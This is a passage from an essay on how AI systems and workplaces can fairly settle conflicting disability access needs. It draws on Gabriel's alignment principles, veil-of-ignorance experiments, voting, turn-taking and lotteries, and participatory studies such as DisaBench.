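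Such a test could record what people manage to do as well as which answer they prefer. Suppose the sighted employees dislike format B but can work from it without much trouble. Then 90 people can do their jobs with format A, and all 100 can do them with format B. If the company scores each employee 1 for being able to work from the document and 0 otherwise, B wins under every objective in the table, including the plain sum. If the sighted employees can't do their jobs with B, they have an access need too, and the company still has to choose between the groups.

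## Who should decide, and by what procedure

If sighted employees can't do their jobs with one format and blind employees can't do theirs with the other, people may agree on all the facts and still disagree about which format to use. They might find it easier to agree on a fair way to decide.

Gabriel thinks the main challenge for AI alignment in general is finding principles that people could accept as fair. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into powerful systems would impose it on people who hold other reasonable beliefs. He proposes three ways to find fair principles.

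### Principles people already share

One route is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or philosophies support the same principle for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate for such a principle is human rights. One person may support them because they believe human life is sacred, and another because they believe these rights promote welfare.

Relying on rights protects a disabled minority from being outvoted by ninety colleagues. However, Gabriel points out that rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods and services would guide designers better but have less support. Many access needs fall into the second group, because someone has to provide the captions or pay the interpreter. Like the duty to accommodate, rights can't settle the conflict in the meeting, because both sides have them.

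Gabriel describes a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found growing agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what these mean. For example, a company that gives everyone the same format and one that gives blind employees a different format could both call their policy fair. Companies had written more of the documents than any other kind of organisation, and few came from Africa or South America.

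### Choosing without knowing who you will be

A second route is to work out what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which they don't know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe. More tentatively, he suggests that they might want to keep some human control over it and give priority to the worst off.

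How a small minority fares depends on what people behind the veil know and how cautious they are. Suppose format A is worth 1 to each of 90 sighted users and 0 to each of 10 blind users, while format B is worth 0.85 to each sighted user and 1 to each blind user. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 users can expect 0.90 from A and 0.865 from B, so they should choose A if they care only about the average.

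A cautious person might not want a one in ten chance of getting nothing. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a principle about risk-taking to argue that the interests of the worse off matter more. In a simple version of this reasoning, a cautious person starts with the worst they could get, then adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability:

$$A: 0 + 0.9^2 \times 1 = 0.81 \qquad B: 0.85 + 0.1^2 \times 0.15 \approx 0.85$$

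This person would choose B. But if B were worth only 0.2 to each sighted user, its score would fall to about 0.21, and even this person would choose A.

These calculations require knowing how many people are in each group. *Avoiding Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* objects that, for some principles, people couldn't plausibly know this. An AI developer often doesn't know it either, since many users don't disclose a disability. If people behind the veil had no idea how large each group was, they couldn't dismiss the blind users' position as unlikely, which would probably help the minority.

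In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose in five studies with 2,508 participants, who played a computer game about harvesting trees. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), each participant belonged to a group with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. The game randomly gave each participant one of four fields, some much harder to harvest than others.

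Participants chose between two principles for the assistant. Under the "maximising" principle, it would mainly help in the dense fields, where its help produced the largest total harvest. Under the "prioritising" principle, it would help the disadvantaged players. Half the participants chose without knowing which field would be theirs (Google DeepMind, 2023).

Participants behind the veil prioritised the worst off more often than those who knew which field was theirs, and were more likely to endorse that principle on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to greater concern for fairness, and found that neither political views nor attitudes to risk explained it. So the participants seem to have favoured the worst off for a different reason from the cautious person in the calculation above.

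This is good evidence that knowing one's own position changes which principle one supports, but weaker evidence about small minorities. With four fields, each participant had a substantial chance of getting a bad one, whereas the chance of having a rare impairment may be one in several thousand. Participants could also easily understand what a bad field would mean for them. A sighted person may badly misjudge what being blind is like, and the veil doesn't correct that.

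Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, reviewed surveys and laboratory experiments and found that people choose differently behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know which position they will hold, than when they act as a planner deciding for others. A developer could therefore get different principles from the same people by changing how it asks. A large fraction of people also reject the principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Schokkaert and Tarroux conclude that a majority won't necessarily support policies that favour the worst off.

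### Putting it to a vote

Gabriel's remaining approach is social choice, which combines individual views into a collective decision. One version continually adds up people's ethical preferences, much as preference training adds up ratings. He objects that people's preferences are often inconsistent. Economists have also proved that every rule for turning individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness.

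The meeting shows how voting can go wrong. Suppose the three participants rank the assistant's options as follows:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Speech | Text | Silence |
| Deaf | Text | Silence | Speech |
| Easily distracted | Silence | Speech | Text |

Of three users sharing an assistant, two might prefer speech to text, two text to silence, and two silence to speech. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can decide the result. For example, if they vote between speech and text, and then between the winner and silence, the assistant will stay silent.

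In larger groups, a disabled minority would often be outvoted. But voting treats voters as equals and gives people a reason to accept a result they dislike. Gabriel also discusses a proposal to reserve voting and discussion for an AI system's fundamental rules and to delegate the lower-level ones. The company could follow it by having employees vote on a general rule, such as taking turns when needs conflict, but not on whether a particular blind colleague gets spoken updates.

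A committee has voted on Gorman's access needs, and Gorman has also had to work out a conflict alone with the other person. Gorman was hurt by how little anyone seemed to care what the experience would be like, and came to care less about whether the outcome was fair. A vote on a general rule, held before anyone asks for anything, would at least spare people this. It would still need limits that protect minorities, and Gabriel suggests that his three routes can be combined.

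### Turns and lotteries

Gorman rejects strength of preference, suffering, unchangeability and minority membership as complete answers, then considers a fifth approach. Some conflicts may have no right answer when considered one at a time, because the reasons on the two sides can't be measured on one scale. People could still share access fairly over time. If the same people keep facing the same conflict, they can take turns. If the people or their needs keep changing, they can use a lottery to choose which claim to meet.

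Taking turns requires deciding what to share equally. Suppose a team has 12 weekly meetings. One participant is blind and needs spoken updates, and two others can follow only if the assistant is silent.

| What counts equally | Meetings with speech | Silent meetings | Meetings the blind participant can follow | Meetings each of the others can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two competing claims | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
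| The three participants | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

If each claim counts equally, speech and silence get six meetings each. If each person's ability to take part counts equally, someone has their need met less often when meeting it would exclude several others. Gorman calls the second option equality of participation, but in this example the first is the one that lets everyone follow the same number of meetings.

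The second schedule lets more people follow overall, with 20 attendances instead of 18. But it protects the minority less as the majority grows. With nine colleagues who needed silence, the blind participant could follow only about one meeting in ten. Equal claims would still give the blind participant half the meetings, which the nine colleagues might reasonably consider too many.

Because some meetings matter more than others, the team could instead let each participant reserve a few in advance. Nobody could then claim every meeting was vital, though two people might still want the same one.

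A lottery suits the two deaf employees who need the same interpreter, but it can be harsh on individuals. Someone with a 50% chance in each draw would lose five in a row about 3% of the time. If the company kept records, it could make such streaks less likely by improving the odds of people who lost recently. A lottery would work badly for a chatbot choosing between a frank answer about painkillers and a guarded one, because users could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted.

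Gorman also considers relying on relationships instead of procedures. The disability activist Mia Mingus uses "access intimacy" to describe the feeling that another person understands and anticipates your access needs. People who care about each other in this way may find solutions they would miss by following a schedule, and they may share the work more fairly. But access intimacy doesn't provide a way to decide what to do when needs still conflict. Relying on it could also push disabled people into sharing intimate details with colleagues they don't trust. Any workplace assistant that encourages people to explain themselves carries the same risk.

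### Examining a conflict before settling it

Some researchers think designers are too quick to try to resolve conflicts between users' needs. Tang and Piper studied a water-sports organisation that had approached them for help with its communication problems. In 2025, they interviewed 17 staff, athletes and parents and observed practices and events for about 24 hours.

The director of one club, who has low vision, decided against letting members vote on a communication tool. He thought a vote would be "a recipe for disaster", since everyone might have picked text messages, which made it hard to add new people. The club let the coaches of each programme choose instead, which the director called a "game changer". Another club had its board vote on the choice.

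It also meant that coaches, few of whom were disabled, set the terms for disabled athletes. The director expected blind members to search message threads for answers before asking a question. Some objected, and the leadership eventually concluded that they were willing but lacked the technical skills. Things improved once they learned how. The organisation also asked a deaf person interested in an event to bring an interpreter. The person was offended and replied that providing one was the organisation's job.

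Tang and Piper argue that such conflicts are useful because they show who has power and who does the extra work. Blind members had trouble with Slack and TeamSnap partly because the makers of workplace software had neglected people who don't use a screen. If an organisation rushes to a solution, the people with the least power may have to adapt, and their effort goes unnoticed. Tang and Piper want organisations to make their decisions transparent, keep looking for harm, and repair it. For AI systems, they suggest backup options such as human help, and remedies when something goes wrong.

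But a deployed system still has to do something. If the meeting assistant stays silent while its users reflect on power, the easily distracted participant gets their way by default. The organisation had to choose its tools, and its members needed to know when practice was. A study of one organisation also can't show that examining conflicts leads to better results than settling them quickly.

However, a decision can be temporary. The assistant could alternate between speech and silence this month while the company finds out who has missed what and why nobody bought earphones. This seems the best use of Tang and Piper's argument, since a quick decision does the most damage when nobody reviews it.

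### Disabled people's part in the decision

Who takes part can matter as much as the procedure. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), who work at Microsoft, built *DisaBench* to test how language models handle disability, and gave disabled people a direct say in what counts as harm. Over 100 disabled people helped identify the kinds of harm to test for in five hour-long online workshops. Disabled contributors could then effectively veto items on the list, because the team dropped a proposed harm if the people it would affect didn't recognise it as meaningful.

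The final list had 12 categories, including dangerous advice, pity and stereotyping. The team wrote 175 prompts and collected 525 answers from three models. Some prompts were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person could cook an egg, and one answer to that question suggested touching the hot pan. OpenAI's automatic content filter caught only about 1% of the answers that the disabled raters had labelled harmful.

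The four raters had experience between them of mobility impairments, neurodiversity, mental illness and low vision. Two of them judged each of the 525 answers, and they disagreed on 143 (27.2%). Agreement was lowest on pity, where it was barely better than chance. Each rater gave the highest harm ratings to the categories closest to their own disability.

A fifth rater, who was an expert in testing AI systems but had no lived experience of disability, settled the disputes, calling 57 of the answers harmful and 86 safe. So a process meant to put disabled people in charge gave someone else the final say on the answers they disagreed about. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater noticed fewer subtle harms than raters whose own experience matched the category, and recommend having several people settle disputes in future.

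A veto is a sensible way to stop outsiders from deciding what hurts disabled people, but it can't resolve an access conflict. If all three participants in the meeting could veto any option that shut them out, between them they would reject speech, text and silence.

Inside companies, disabled people often have much less influence. For *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at one large technology company. A safety analyst said tests covered gender, race and religion, but disability "was never a focus area". A manager said the company aimed for 10% of research participants to be disabled, or two people in a typical sample of 20. If one disabled person in ten were deaf, two disabled participants chosen at random would include a deaf person only 19% of the time.

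Sometimes nobody deliberately decided to leave disabled people out. One data scientist excluded some speech recordings that were unintelligible, probably because the speakers had speech disabilities, since there was no plan for such data. Another employee tried to study people who used assistive technology at work, but the team had moved on by the time approval came.

Moharana and colleagues interviewed employees at a company that had two sets of rules that could conflict. One team wanted to let blind users ask questions about images, but a safety filter blocked descriptions of sexual content that sighted users could see for themselves. A safety analyst thought blind users should get the descriptions anyway. Employees were often unsure whether a problem fell under accessibility or AI safety, and who should pay to fix it. The interviews all come from one company, so other developers may do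 better.

### What participation can and can't do

In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) want to go further than consultation. Their title draws on "crip", a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed. They propose that AI researchers expose the assumptions about normal bodies and minds built into their systems, treat disabled people's knowledge as expertise, and recognise the work disabled people do to create access.

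People who stutter disagreed with the existing labels on more than 25% of the clips in a widely cited collection of stuttered speech. Labellers who don't stutter tended to follow rigid rules or rely on audible features, while labellers who stutter also picked up on breathing and tone. This shows that the choice of labellers can change what a speech system learns. It doesn't prove that the labellers who stutter were right, since even professionals disagree about where a stutter begins, and *DisaBench* found similar disagreement among disabled raters.

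Disabled people's knowledge sometimes changes the goal as well. Many navigation systems treat the widest open space as the best route for a blind pedestrian. Tang and colleagues point out that objects along the way are often useful landmarks, so a route designed to avoid them could be harder to follow.

Much of this work is unpaid. In Moharana and colleagues' interviews, employees tested models in their own time, and a group for disabled staff collected feedback and lobbied executives. One manager did unassigned accessibility work for about six months before the company found more resources for it. Such work gets results, but it also lets a company put off hiring anyone. Listening to and labelling one's own stutter can also bring up strong, painful emotions. A developer that depends on this knowledge should pay for it and let people refuse to provide it without losing access.

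It is harder to keep people with one disability from speaking for all disabled people. The *DisaBench* team had no Deaf members and relied on workshops and published research instead. *Cripping AI* has no deaf or blind authors, although two of its three main examples concern deaf and blind people, and it acknowledges that not every disabled person wants to be called "crip". Adding members from more groups would help, but it would also bring more disagreement. Even people with the same disability can have conflicting needs, as did the two people with night blindness who needed opposite screen settings.

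People who had no part in a decision need a way to challenge it. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that institutions have to keep assessing whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. He gives the example of predictive policing, where the communities most affected have the least ability to correct the model.

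The company could let any participant reopen the meeting arrangement without disclosing a diagnosis, and require a named manager to reply within a week. That manager would need a budget to buy any equipment participants need, such as earphones for the blind participant.
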